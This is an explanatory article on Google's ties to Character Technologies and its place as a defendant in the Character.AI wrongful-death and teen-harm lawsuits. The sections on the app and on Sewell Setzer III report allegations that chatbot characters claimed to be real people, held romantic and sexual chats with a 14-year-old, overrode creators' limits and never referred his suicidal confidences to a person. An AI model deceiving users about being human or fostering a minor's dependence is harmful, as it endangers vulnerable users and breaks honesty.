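# Why Google was a defendant in the Character.AI teen harm lawsuits

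## The lawsuits, the companies and the law in brief

Google was a defendant in the Character.AI lawsuits because of its ties to Character Technologies, the startup that made and ran the app, where people talk with chatbot characters. The startup's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built chatbots at Google before leaving in 2021. Google later supplied the startup with computing power and held a convertible note from it, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, Google licensed the startup's technology and rehired both founders in a deal that Insurance Journal (2025) put at $2.7 billion.

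Megan Garcia, a mother in Orlando, Florida, sued on 22 October 2024, less than three months after that deal. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide in February, aged 14, after ten months of talking with characters on the app. Her lawyers' case page, Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, describes hers as the first wrongful death suit (a claim that someone else's wrongdoing caused a death) against an AI chatbot company. Other families also filed suits, including three in two days of September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

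In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let Garcia's claims against Google go ahead. The 2024 deal had made Google's connection to Character.AI obvious, but the court relied mostly on earlier events: the founders' work on the technology while at Google, what Google's researchers knew of its dangers, and the cloud computing Google sold to the startup. Google has denied any involvement in developing Character.AI's products (Fortune, 2025). The parties agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, so no jury has decided who was right.

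### The app and the people who used it

Character Technologies put Character.AI on the web in September 2022 and released a phone app the following year. A user picks a character, types a message and gets a reply in that character's manner, much as in any messaging app. The characters include celebrities, figures from novels and television, tutors, job interviewers and therapists. All the replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from huge amounts of text and generates new text to fit whatever it receives.

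Users can also make characters, a process Garcia described in her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024). The creator enters a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a "definition", usually sample dialogue. The greeting appears exactly as written, and the model generates everything after that, using the creator's entries as background. Creators can keep a character private or open it to everyone, but they cannot read other people's conversations with it.

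Section 230, a US statute, largely protects online services from liability for what their users post, so it matters legally who wrote a character's replies. Character.AI might have argued that each character was the work of the user who made it. Garcia alleged that the replies were the company's own content. She also alleged that the company's model could override a creator's wishes, so that a character instructed not to behave sexually might do so anyway.

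Much of her case concerned how human the characters seemed. She alleged that an ellipsis appeared beside a character's name as if someone were typing, that replies contained an "Uhm" or a stutter, and that many characters told users who asked that they were real people.

The app was free, with a premium version at $9.99 a month. Garcia's complaint put the number of paying subscribers at about 139,000 and the running costs at $30 million a month. Those subscribers would have brought in roughly $1.4 million a month. If the figures are even roughly right, subscriptions could not have covered the startup's costs, and whoever financed it or provided its computers was unusually important to it.

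The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who has also sued Character.AI, counted more than 20 million monthly users. According to a filing by state attorneys general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by 13 March 2025, of which over 2.1 million, just under a tenth, had a declared age under 18. The company's chief executive gave about the same share for monthly users in autumn 2025, in eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Both figures probably understate the share of children, since the states also said that the app had no adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025 and that a child could simply enter an earlier birth year. In Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), 9% of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 said that they used Character.AI, compared with 59%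 for ChatGPT.

The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) linked this decision to the lawsuits. The ban took effect on 25 November 2025, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Character Technologies entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). This US procedure lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The app is still running, and the company has chosen a buyer for it. The court hearing on the sale is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

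### Sewell Setzer III

Most of what the public knows about Sewell's use of the app comes from his mother's court filings. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida retells her account and, as the procedure required, assumes it is true.

Sewell downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He talked mostly with characters modelled on people in the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, but also with others, including a teacher and a supposedly licensed therapist. Some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a single day without one of the characters, Daenerys Targaryen, and felt that he had fallen in love with it.

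Garcia alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and left the junior varsity basketball team. Later he began paying for the premium version. His schoolwork and mental health kept getting worse, and his parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and attributed his problems to social media.

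On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone, meaning to keep it until the end of the school year. He found it on 28 February, exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys character and died by suicide that day. (At one point the court's order misprints the year as 2025. Garcia's complaint, from October 2024, has the correct date.)

Garcia, a lawyer, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the chatbot never advised her son to talk to a person when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. In that statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she called his death avoidable. Her complaint sought damages and an order against the companies to prevent the same thing from happening to another child.

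The defendants never had to answer this account at a trial. At trial, much would have depended on how far the app, rather than something else, was responsible for Sewell's decline. Either side could have used the therapist's diagnosis or mistaken guess about social media.

### The defendants in the Florida case

Garcia sued in the federal court in Orlando. Besides fifty unnamed "Does", the usual placeholders for people or companies that a plaintiff may identify later, she named five defendants:

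- Character Technologies, the startup.
- Noam Shazeer, co-founder, who at Google had helped to develop the transformer, the design on which today's large language models rest.
- Daniel De Freitas, co-founder, who had led the Google team behind LaMDA, a conversational language model.
- Google LLC, the company that had employed both men and that hired them again in 2024.
- Alphabet Inc., Google's parent company.

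At a hearing on 28 April 2025, Garcia's side said that she wished to drop Alphabet from the case. The Florida court dismissed the claims against Alphabet without prejudice, so she could bring them again. The other four were still defendants when she testified in the Senate that September.

### Who is liable for what

The ordinary rules of liability favoured Google. A company is normally liable for its own acts, not those of other companies. If a removal firm damages a parked car, the car's owner has a claim against that firm but not against a rival, even if the two firms share a landlord and the foreman used to work for the rival.

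The same goes for most of the people who do business with a company. If a restaurant gives its diners food poisoning, its shareholders may lose what they invested, but the diners cannot collect from the shareholders' savings. They also cannot collect from the bank that lent the money for the kitchen, the utility that supplies the gas, or an office that regularly orders lunch there.

Under Florida law, a plaintiff can hold a company's owners liable for its wrongdoing only by showing that they dominated it completely and used it fraudulently or for some other improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. A supplier of routine business services does not become an accomplice simply because its customer does wrong.

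Google could claim nearly all of these roles. It had lent money to Character Technologies on terms that could have made it a shareholder, and it sold the startup cloud services. After August 2024 it was also a customer of sorts, because it had paid for a licence. Google told the court that it had not made or distributed Character.AI, and that being an investor and service provider did not make it liable.

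Garcia therefore needed to show that Google itself had done something wrong. In the restaurant analogy, she had to show that Google was less like the gas utility and more like a butcher who had sold the kitchen bad chicken, or a business partner who knew the chicken was bad and helped serve it. Insurance Journal wrote in March 2025 that other companies might think twice about deals like the one of August 2024 if Google failed to persuade the judge that it should be shielded.

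The case involves two kinds of claim, which require different proof. Under strict product liability, a maker or seller must pay for the harm a defective product causes, however careful the company was. A family whose new water heater bursts has to prove that the heater was defective and that the defect hurt them. They don't have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless or knew of the fault. The court cited a water heater, a car and a chair as standard examples of products, all of them solid objects. An app is not obviously the same sort of thing, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, to which strict liability would not apply.

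Negligence requires both carelessness and a duty to take care. A shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts out no warning sign is negligent towards a customer who slips. In Florida, such a duty arises when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others and that person can control the risk.

A defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless it owed that person a legal duty, typically as a hospital does to a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that none of the defendants had physical custody of her son, so she had to base her negligence claim on other grounds, mainly the foreseeable risk she said they had created.

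The May 2025 order ruled on motions to dismiss, which are requests by defendants to end a claim early, and did not finally decide any of these claims. On such a motion, the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, reads them in the plaintiff's favour and asks whether the defendant could be legally liable on those facts. Suppose a woman sues her neighbour because his tree fell on her car, and alleges that he knew the tree was rotten. The judge asks only whether he would have to pay if he knew. Whether he did know is decided later, on the evidence. The allegations must still be plausible, and the judge need not accept a legal conclusion that the plaintiff presents as a fact.

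Garcia alleged that Google had received access to Character.AI's user data, including Sewell's. On that basis she claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that Google had gained a benefit from him that it would be unfair to let it keep. The court let the claim proceed but noted that the allegation might turn out to be untrue in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

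## From Google's chatbot research to a startup on Google's cloud, 2020 to 2023

De Freitas was building a chatbot at Google as early as 2017, at first alone, according to the complaint two Texas families filed in *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024) in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. By January 2020 he had a team and a working system called Meena. LaMDA succeeded it, and he and Shazeer failed to persuade Google to release LaMDA.

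### Meena

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena and how it was trained. "Open-domain" means the chatbot could talk about anything, unlike a program that only books flights or answers questions about a phone bill. The paper's first author is De Freitas, whose full name is Daniel de Freitas Adiwardana, according to *Chatbot Startup Character Seeks $250 Million, Testing Investor Appetite for AI* (Victor, Clark and Woo). Shazeer was not an author, but the team used methods he had helped invent.

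The team split public social media conversations into pairs, each made up of a message and up to seven that came before it. It removed messages that were very short, often repeated or, according to a commercial filter, possibly offensive. That left 867 million pairs, containing about 40 billion words.

The model then predicted each reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusted the model's 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the words people had written more likely. The model learned to tell jokes and ask about someone's day because people do these things online, without anyone writing rules for doing so.

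The main automatic metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perfect predictor would score 1. Meena scored 10.2, roughly equivalent to choosing each token from ten equally likely candidates. In conversation, Meena generated 20 possible replies and sent the one to which it assigned the highest probability.

The team also paid people to chat with Meena and judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other conversations. Averaged across the two measures, Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for humans and no more than 56% for any other chatbot in the comparison. When the team separately asked judges which replies looked human-like, the results closely matched these scores.

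Google's researchers were trying to make a chatbot sound human in 2020, more than four years before Garcia called this a defect. But they told the people who chatted with Meena that it was a chatbot, because they did not want to reward a machine for passing itself off as a person. Garcia's complaint was partly that Character.AI's characters passed themselves off as people.

### LaMDA

Shazeer joined the project, which became LaMDA, and Google introduced it in May 2021. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) published a technical account, *LaMDA*, in January 2022. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words.

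LaMDA's training had two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages and public dialogue. Researchers across Google also used the resulting general language model for other work, such as writing programs, according to Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022).

The second stage, fine-tuning, made the model better at conversation. Paid workers held thousands of conversations with it, and others labelled its replies as sensible, specific, interesting or unsafe. Some of the workers tried to provoke bad answers. The model learned from these labels to grade its own drafts. Before answering a user, it generated several candidate replies, dropped any that scored too low on safety and ranked the rest, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interest. It also learned to look up facts with a search tool.

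Making LaMDA bigger improved its conversation but did little for its safety. Fine-tuning made it safer, although Thoppilan and colleagues said it still fell well short of the human workers on that measure. Anyone who rebuilt the large model without the fine-tuning would therefore have a fluent chatbot with few protections.

In one experiment, the researchers opened a conversation with a single greeting in which the model introduced itself as Mount Everest and invited questions. With only that greeting to guide it, the model stayed in role in 91% of its messages, according to human judges. Someone creating a character on Character.AI uses much the same method, supplying a greeting and some sample dialogue.

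### What the researchers warned about

The LaMDA paper contains three warnings that bear on the families' claims:

- The safety scores did not capture harm that builds up slowly, and the paper's example was a user who develops a dependency on the chatbot.
- People tend to treat human-like systems as social beings even when they know better. They may, for instance, respond to a chatbot's apparent confidences with their own.
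- Conversation with such systems could one day be hard to tell from conversation with a person, and people might be deceived or manipulated, whether or not anyone intended it.

The paper also said that workers aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among those who rated the model. The safety ratings were therefore a poor guide to how the model would affect a 14-year-old.

The Texas complaint dates this paper to January 2021, but it appeared in January 2022. By then De Freitas and Shazeer had left Google, and a note beside their names marks the work as done while they were there. Google published the paper's warning about dependency eight months before Character.AI opened to the public. The paper has some sixty authors, who may not all have written or even read every paragraph, but the two founders would have had trouble claiming that the idea was new to them.

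Garcia's complaint relied on an older warning from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models in general. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote it with four other Google scientists and a University of Washington researcher, according to Fortune (2020). Garcia quoted its observation that people are ready to read any text in a language they know as meaningful, and as the message of someone who is accountable for it. A chatbot's text has no such person behind it, and according to Garcia, Sewell read too much into it.

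Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said in a leaked email that the paper did not meet the company's standards. Gebru and members of her team disputed that. She left Google in December 2020. More than 5,300 people, including over 2,200 Google employees, signed a letter protesting the company's treatment of her.

The Texas families went too far in describing the passage as a warning about LaMDA specifically, since the row over the paper took place five months before Google introduced LaMDA. But the row makes it hard to argue that Google's management overlooked the paper.

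In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly suggested that LaMDA had become sentient, and Google fired him. If an engineer who worked with the system could come to believe this, a teenager might too.

### The refusal and the departure

De Freitas had wanted to release Meena, but Google's leaders had turned him down. He and Shazeer tried again with LaMDA. They asked Google to give outside researchers access to it, build it into Google Assistant (the company's voice helper) and later offer a public demonstration, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. Executives refused several times. People who knew of the discussions told the Journal that they did so at least once because the program did not meet Google's standards for the safety and fairness of AI systems.

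The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the same account from Garcia's complaint and dated the refusal to 2021. Neither the court nor the Journal said which dangers the executives had in mind. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Dean later gave some public reasons for Google's caution about such models, including worries about bias, toxic language and safety, particularly in search. Gizmodo also described a risk to Google's reputation, because people might trust its other products less if a chatbot produced hateful misinformation.

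These worries differ from the harm in the lawsuits. A company can hold back a chatbot because it might insult people or get facts wrong, without imagining that a boy might fall in love with it. The refusal is good evidence that Google thought LaMDA wasn't ready for the public. The LaMDA paper is much better evidence of what Google's researchers knew about emotional dependence.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked the two men to stay and keep working on the chatbot, according to Business Insider. They left anyway and founded Character Technologies in November 2021.

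Shazeer explained his reasons in later interviews. He said there was "just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". Garcia's lawyers quoted the remark, and The Verge Today (2024) reported it. He also wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. Garcia cited two podcasts from early 2023 in her Senate statement. In one, Shazeer said the technology was not perfect but he wanted people to have it quickly and use it as they liked. In the other, he said he had started the company to build it and launch as fast as possible.

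The Texas complaint says that Shazeer talked about having fun and accelerating the technology before he left Google, but the interview it cites is from September 2023, nearly two years after he left. The date matters a little because Google would have learned what he was planning from a public remark in 2021 but could not have from one in 2023.

The families took "brand risk" to mean that the founders left Google to escape its safety rules. It could also be an ordinary complaint about a big employer that was cautious about its reputation. Shazeer was talking about the risk to the company and did not say he thought the product would hurt anyone.

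### Money and chips

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, about ten months after the founders left Google and two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In October, Shazeer told the Washington Post that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form".

In March 2023 the startup raised $150 million from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and other investors. Huang, writing in The Information, gave the company's valuation as $1 billion. The Florida court put the round at $193 million, but this seems to be the total from all rounds, because *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* gives the same figure for everything the company had raised before the 2024 deal.

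A chatbot company spends much of its money on specialised chips. Running a language model mostly means multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these calculations at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first made for video games, does thousands. A tensor processing unit (TPU) is Google's own chip, designed specifically for this arithmetic.

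The company needs the chips partly for training. Google used 1,024 TPU chips for nearly 58 days to pre-train the largest LaMDA model, which would have taken a single chip about 160 years.

The other job is answering users, which continues for as long as the service runs. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. At LaMDA's size, that is about 270 billion operations per token, or about 14 trillion for a fifty-token reply. Character Technologies' models may have been larger or smaller than LaMDA, but the company had millions of users, many of whom chatted for hours. Most software costs almost nothing to run for one more user, but a chatbot company pays for the computing behind every reply.

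The startup's interim chief executive later told the Financial Times that training the most advanced models had become "insanely expensive", as Capital Brief reported.

### The cloud partnership

Most startups rent these chips from a cloud provider, a company that lets customers use its data centres over the internet. On 10 May 2023, Google Cloud (2023) and Character Technologies announced that the startup had chosen Google as its preferred provider. The startup would use TPUs and Nvidia's H100 GPUs to train and run its models, and Google's database software to handle its growing number of users.

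The 10 May announcement expanded an existing relationship between Google and the startup. According to the announcement, the startup was already using Google Cloud for its core infrastructure, and Shazeer said that it had recognised the technology's strength "from day one". The earlier relationship matters for the timeline because Sewell downloaded the app on 14 April 2023, almost four weeks before the announcement.

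The Texas complaint alleges that Character.AI could not have operated without Google's cloud services. Its best evidence is a Google Cloud video from August 2023 in which Myle Ott, the startup's founding engineer, talked about how the company used Google's chips. According to the complaint, he said that without Google's GPUs and TPUs, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product".

Ott was in a position to know, but he was speaking in a promotional video, where customers tend to praise the product. The app certainly needed chips of this kind, but it is less clear that they had to come from Google. Other cloud companies rent out Nvidia GPUs, though moving software written for TPUs takes work, and the best chips were scarce in 2023.

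The partnership was also not unusual. Three months earlier, Anthropic (2023), another AI startup, had announced that it would train and run its models on Google Cloud's GPUs and TPUs. One question for the Florida court was whether Google had given Character Technologies more than an ordinary customer gets.

### The convertible note

The May 2023 announcement does not mention a loan or an investment. But the Florida court, citing both Garcia's complaint and Google's own motion, said that Google had received a convertible note in exchange for its cloud services. In effect, the startup had paid for at least some of its computing with debt that could convert into shares.

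A note like this often turns into shares when the company next sells shares to investors, usually on better terms than the new investors get. Until then, the lender owns no part of the company. The note gave Google a financial interest in the startup's success, but such an interest does not by itself amount to control.

The court did not say how large the note was. The closest figure is in the Texas complaint, which values the computing that Google provided at "at least tens of millions of dollars". The families made that estimate "on information and belief", meaning they believed it but could not yet prove it. The note may also have been for a different amount than the computing was worth.

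*Google in talks to invest in AI startup Character.AI* (Hu, 2023), a Reuters report from that November, gives a larger figure. Two sources told Hu that Google was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, and a third said that it might take the form of convertible notes. The startup wanted money to train models and keep up with demand. The report does not show that Google ever paid such a sum, or that the note in the court's order was that large. Google gave up that note as part of the 2024 deal.

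### What the founders took from Google

People who say that Character.AI "came from Google" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The founders used what they had learned at Google. De Freitas had spent years there working on chatbots that could talk about anything, and Shazeer had worked on LaMDA with him. They then started a company that made such chatbots, and the announcement of the cloud partnership advertised their experience. But engineers always take their skills with them when they change jobs, and that does not make their former employer the maker of what they build next.

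**They very likely built on research that Google had published.** The transformer, the design behind LaMDA, had been public since 2017. The Meena paper gave the model's size and explained how the data was prepared and how replies were chosen. The LaMDA paper described itself as a recipe for making more LaMDAs. Any well-funded competitor could have followed these papers, but the founders had a head start because they had helped to write them. The Florida court held that using similar technology that Google had made public would not make Google the supplier of a part of the app.

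The claim that Character.AI's founders took a model or code they had built at Google would tie Google most closely to the product, but it has the weakest public evidence. Both Garcia and the Texas families alleged, on information and belief, that the model underlying Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google".

The families had some circumstantial evidence. According to the Texas complaint, people inside Google told the Wall Street Journal that the two men had begun working on their startup before they left, using technology similar to LaMDA and Meena. If so, they may have written some of the startup's first code while Google was paying them. But similar technology is not necessarily the same technology, and they could have planned the company while at Google without copying any files.

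The launch after ten months is weak evidence about whether the founders built their large language model from scratch. Google had pre-trained LaMDA in under two months and Meena in one, so two of the field's most experienced engineers, with enough money for chips, could have trained a new model in ten months.

Google denied the families' account. Its spokesperson, José Castañeda, told Insurance Journal that the two companies were completely separate and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing the startup's model or technologies. Garcia's lawyers replied that Google had been "instrumental" in designing and developing the product. In court, Google argued that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in Character.AI.

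Castañeda's statement is broad, but it covers only what Google did. The founders could have reused code from their old jobs without Google's help, and perhaps without its knowledge. In that case, both the statement and the allegation that the model was first built at Google would be true. Comparing the startup's early code and training records with LaMDA's could have shown whether the model was first built there.

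## Google's August 2024 deal with Character.AI and its founders

By mid-2024 Character Technologies was losing its early lead. In July, Huang reported that bigger rivals were encroaching on its business and that it was considering deals with some of them. On 2 August it announced a deal under which Google would license its language models, and Shazeer and De Freitas would return to Google, which they had left in 2021.

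### The terms

The announcement did not give a price, and the companies have not published the contract. Public knowledge of the terms therefore comes from Character.AI's statements, reporters' sources and court filings, which are not equally reliable.

The usual figure of $2.7 billion comes from a Wall Street Journal article, quoted by OODA Loop, in which people with knowledge of the deal said Google had written a cheque for around that amount. Garcia used the figure in her complaint, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took it from her, so the court order does not confirm it. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) put the price at over $2 billion.

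In return, Google received a non-exclusive licence to the startup's large language model technology, as Cai (2024) reported in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*. The startup could keep using the models and license them to other companies. It does not seem to have licensed them to anyone else, since the defendants told the Florida court in April 2025 that only Google had a licence. EM360Tech, drawing on a Financial Times interview with the startup's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, described the deal as a one-off licence that covered the models the startup had at that point, but not later ones.

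Google said that Shazeer was bringing "a small number of his colleagues", according to Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024). Three other reports put the share of staff who left at around one in five, but those who left included both founders and much of the research team. A report from The Verge carried by Techyes says about 30 researchers moved and roughly 140 employees stayed, *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* gives 30 out of roughly 130, and EM360Tech says a fifth of the staff left. Those who moved went to work on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

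Google also withdrew its convertible note, according to Garcia's complaint. The court repeated "withdrew" without explaining it. The startup may have repaid the loan, or Google may have cancelled it. Either way, the deal ended one of Google's ties to the startup. In March 2025, a spokeswoman for the startup told Insurance Journal that there was "no ongoing relationship" between the two companies.

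Character.AI kept its app, its users, most of its staff and ownership of its models. It said it would put more effort into post-training (further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use) and would choose between its own models and other companies', according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. But its leaders told staff that the app would switch to freely available models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, according to The Information, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*.

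Two months later, Perella said the company had given up building large models because of the cost (Fortune, 2024). The startup still owned its models, but it had lost many of the people who could have improved them.

### Who received the money

Character.AI's leaders told staff that investors would receive about $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the price in the March 2023 funding round. On those terms, the investors who put $150 million into that round would have received about $375 million seventeen months later.

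Reports differ on whether anyone sold shares. The Verge said that no shares were technically changing hands, although Google was paying investors for the value of their shares. Bloomberg Tax's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) said that investors would have their shares bought out. Perella's account helps reconcile the two. The startup used Google's money to buy out its investors, but the shares did not go to Google. Instead, the startup distributed ownership of the company among its employees, an arrangement he called "maybe unheard of in Silicon Valley".

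According to The Verge's unnamed sources, employees received cash for their vested shares, which they had already earned by staying long enough, and would be paid the same price for the rest as they vested.

International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* cites the Journal's report that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars. Garcia alleged that Google paid him between $750 million and $1 billion for his share. The Verge's sources valued the company at $2.5 billion, so he would have needed to own 30% to 40% of it to receive that much. A stake that size is plausible for a co-founder, but Garcia's figure is still an allegation.

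It is much less clear how much money the startup had left. The announcement promised it more funding, and Garcia alleged that Google was providing enough for 18 months. If Google paid $2.7 billion and the shares cost $2.5 billion, about $200 million remained. That would have lasted less than seven months at the running costs Garcia gave, $30 million a month, though costs presumably fell once the startup stopped training its own large models. The amount remaining could also be quite different, because both totals are rounded figures from unnamed sources.

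### The direction of the licence

In the August 2024 deal, Character Technologies granted Google a licence. The startup's founders had worked on LaMDA at Google before starting the chatbot company, but the deal did not give the company a Google model. Nor did it give Google any shares in the company.

The direction of the licence matters because a company can be liable for a defective part that it supplies for someone else's product. If Google had licensed LaMDA to the startup in 2021, it would have supplied the most important part of Character.AI, and the families could have cited the contract. The 2024 deal licensed Character.AI's technology to Google, which put nothing of Google's into the app.

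The dates also rule the deal out as a cause of Sewell's death, which came more than five months before the announcement.

The licence was more relevant to what Google had gained. Garcia alleged that the startup had developed the licensed models with its users' data, which would mean Google had paid for models built partly from children's conversations. A Google spokesperson told Insurance Journal that Google had not used the startup's models or technologies in its products.

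That denial is easier to believe if Google mainly wanted Shazeer. The Journal reported that people inside Google widely saw his return as the main reason for the payment. International Business Times reported that Google employees did not know what the company would do with the licensed technology. Employees may not know why their company's leaders spent $2.7 billion, but if they were right, the licence was largely a way to pay for hiring people.

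### How a reverse acquihire differs from a merger

Large technology firms have long bought small companies mainly to get their staff, a practice known as an "acquihire". In a reverse acquihire, the large firm hires the staff it wants without buying the company, and usually pays to license the company's technology.

After an ordinary acquisition, the buyer owns the company and can choose its directors. Google owned no shares in Character Technologies, so it had no shareholder's vote on who ran the company or how the app treated teenagers, though it may have had some influence in practice.

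In a reverse acquihire, the debts also stay with the startup, and the large firm does not lose an investment if the startup cannot pay. If two companies instead merge into one, the surviving company takes on everything the other owed. A buyer can avoid this by purchasing the shares and keeping the company as a subsidiary, which still owes its own debts, but those debts reduce the value of the business the buyer paid for.

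Suppose the app harmed a child in 2023. If Character Technologies had merged into Google in 2024, the family could have held Google liable for the startup's conduct. Under the actual deal, their claim for that conduct was against the startup. Courts do make exceptions, for example when an asset purchase is in effect a merger, but the family would have to prove that.

Merger review is the other big difference. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a company planning a large acquisition of shares or assets (the threshold was $119.5 million in 2024) generally has to notify the US government first and then wait, usually 30 days. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department can extend the wait by asking for more information, and can go to court to stop the deal.

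Hiring people does not count as buying shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, because the owner keeps the technology and can license it to someone else. Making the licence non-exclusive therefore helped Google keep the deal from counting as an asset purchase, even if no other company ever wanted a licence.

A deal that avoids advance notice can still be unlawful. The government can investigate it later and ask a court to undo it if it harms competition.

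### Microsoft, Amazon and Google's next deal

Google's deal followed two similar ones earlier that year. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, the startup behind a chatbot called Pi, and licensed its technology. Tech Monitor put the price at $650 million. In June, Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, which was building AI to operate office software. Amazon also paid a licence fee of about $330 million, according to press reports.

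In July 2025 Google made a similar deal with Windsurf, a maker of AI tools for programmers. Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to hire the chief executive and some of the researchers and to take a non-exclusive licence. Within days, another startup, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf.

The prices are not strictly comparable, because some reports count only the licence and others include money for investors or staff. The companies' later paths are more informative. Windsurf's remaining business found a buyer almost immediately. Inflection switched from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses. Character Technologies kept running an app with millions of users, including many teenagers, so it remained exposed to new legal claims as well as old ones.

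### The antitrust inquiries

Bloomberg, citing sources, reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid formal merger review. The inquiry was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. Google replied that it had no ownership stake in the startup, which remained a separate company.

No lawsuit over the deal appears to have followed, and the department does not seem to have said publicly whether it has closed the inquiry. This does not mean it found the deal lawful. The inquiry concerned competition, so even a successful case would not have decided whether Google was responsible for harm to children.

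Google had particular reason to prefer a deal without a formal review. In August 2024 the Justice Department was already suing it in two antitrust cases, one over search and one over advertising technology. Three days after Character.AI announced the deal, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A proposal to buy a leading chatbot company would have reached officials at a bad time for Google, though the deal's other attractions could also explain its form.

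The FTC has looked at similar deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the FTC was investigating Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection, and Reuters reported the next month that the agency was asking Amazon about its deal with Adept. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg that the agency would take a closer look at acquihires generally.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went further in the Inflection case, deciding in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the team and licensing of the technology amounted to a merger under British law, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It cleared the deal because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. The decision did not bind US officials, but it shows that a regulator can review a deal in which no shares are sold.

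### Arguments for and against the structure

The main argument for the deal is that Character Technologies needed one, because its subscriptions did not cover its costs and its rivals were much richer. In *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*, The Decoder doubted that the company could have lasted long on its own. It might have had to close the app or sell in a hurry without Google's money. Under the deal, investors made a profit, employees were paid for their shares, and users kept their characters.

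Speed also mattered. The Verge said the deal seemed to have come together quickly. A full acquisition could have spent months under review while the people Google wanted considered other offers. The deal also let Google avoid buying an app it did not want. Google had refused to release the founders' chatbot when they worked there, and it had little obvious reason to take over one with millions of users and a reputation for romantic role-play.

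Critics object that the deal let Google take the people it valued most and leave the risky business with a company that was now less able to manage it. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". Character Technologies was more than a shell in August 2024, since it still had four-fifths of its staff and a working app, but losing its researchers did real damage.

According to Futurism, part of the damage was to the "closed loop" the founders had sold investors on, in which users' conversations helped to improve the model, and a better model made the app more attractive. Once the startup relied on models from Meta and others, any competitor could start with the same ones. It still had its users and their conversations, but much less of the technical advantage that had supposedly made it worth a billion dollars.

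A year after the deal, the startup's executives were discussing a sale with potential buyers and talking to investors about raising a few hundred million dollars at a hoped-for valuation above $1 billion, according to Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*. In October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 and sought to sell all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

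Whether the deal was unfair to the families depends largely on what the companies knew when the investors were paid, and on how much money was left in the startup. Garcia did not sue until October 2024, so at the time of the August deal there was no wrongful death suit to set money aside for. But Insurance Journal, citing a report in The Information, said that Google had told the startup in early 2024 that it might remove the app from its Play store over concerns that it could be unsafe for teenagers, and that the startup responded by strengthening its filters. The source was one unnamed former employee, and Google declined to comment.

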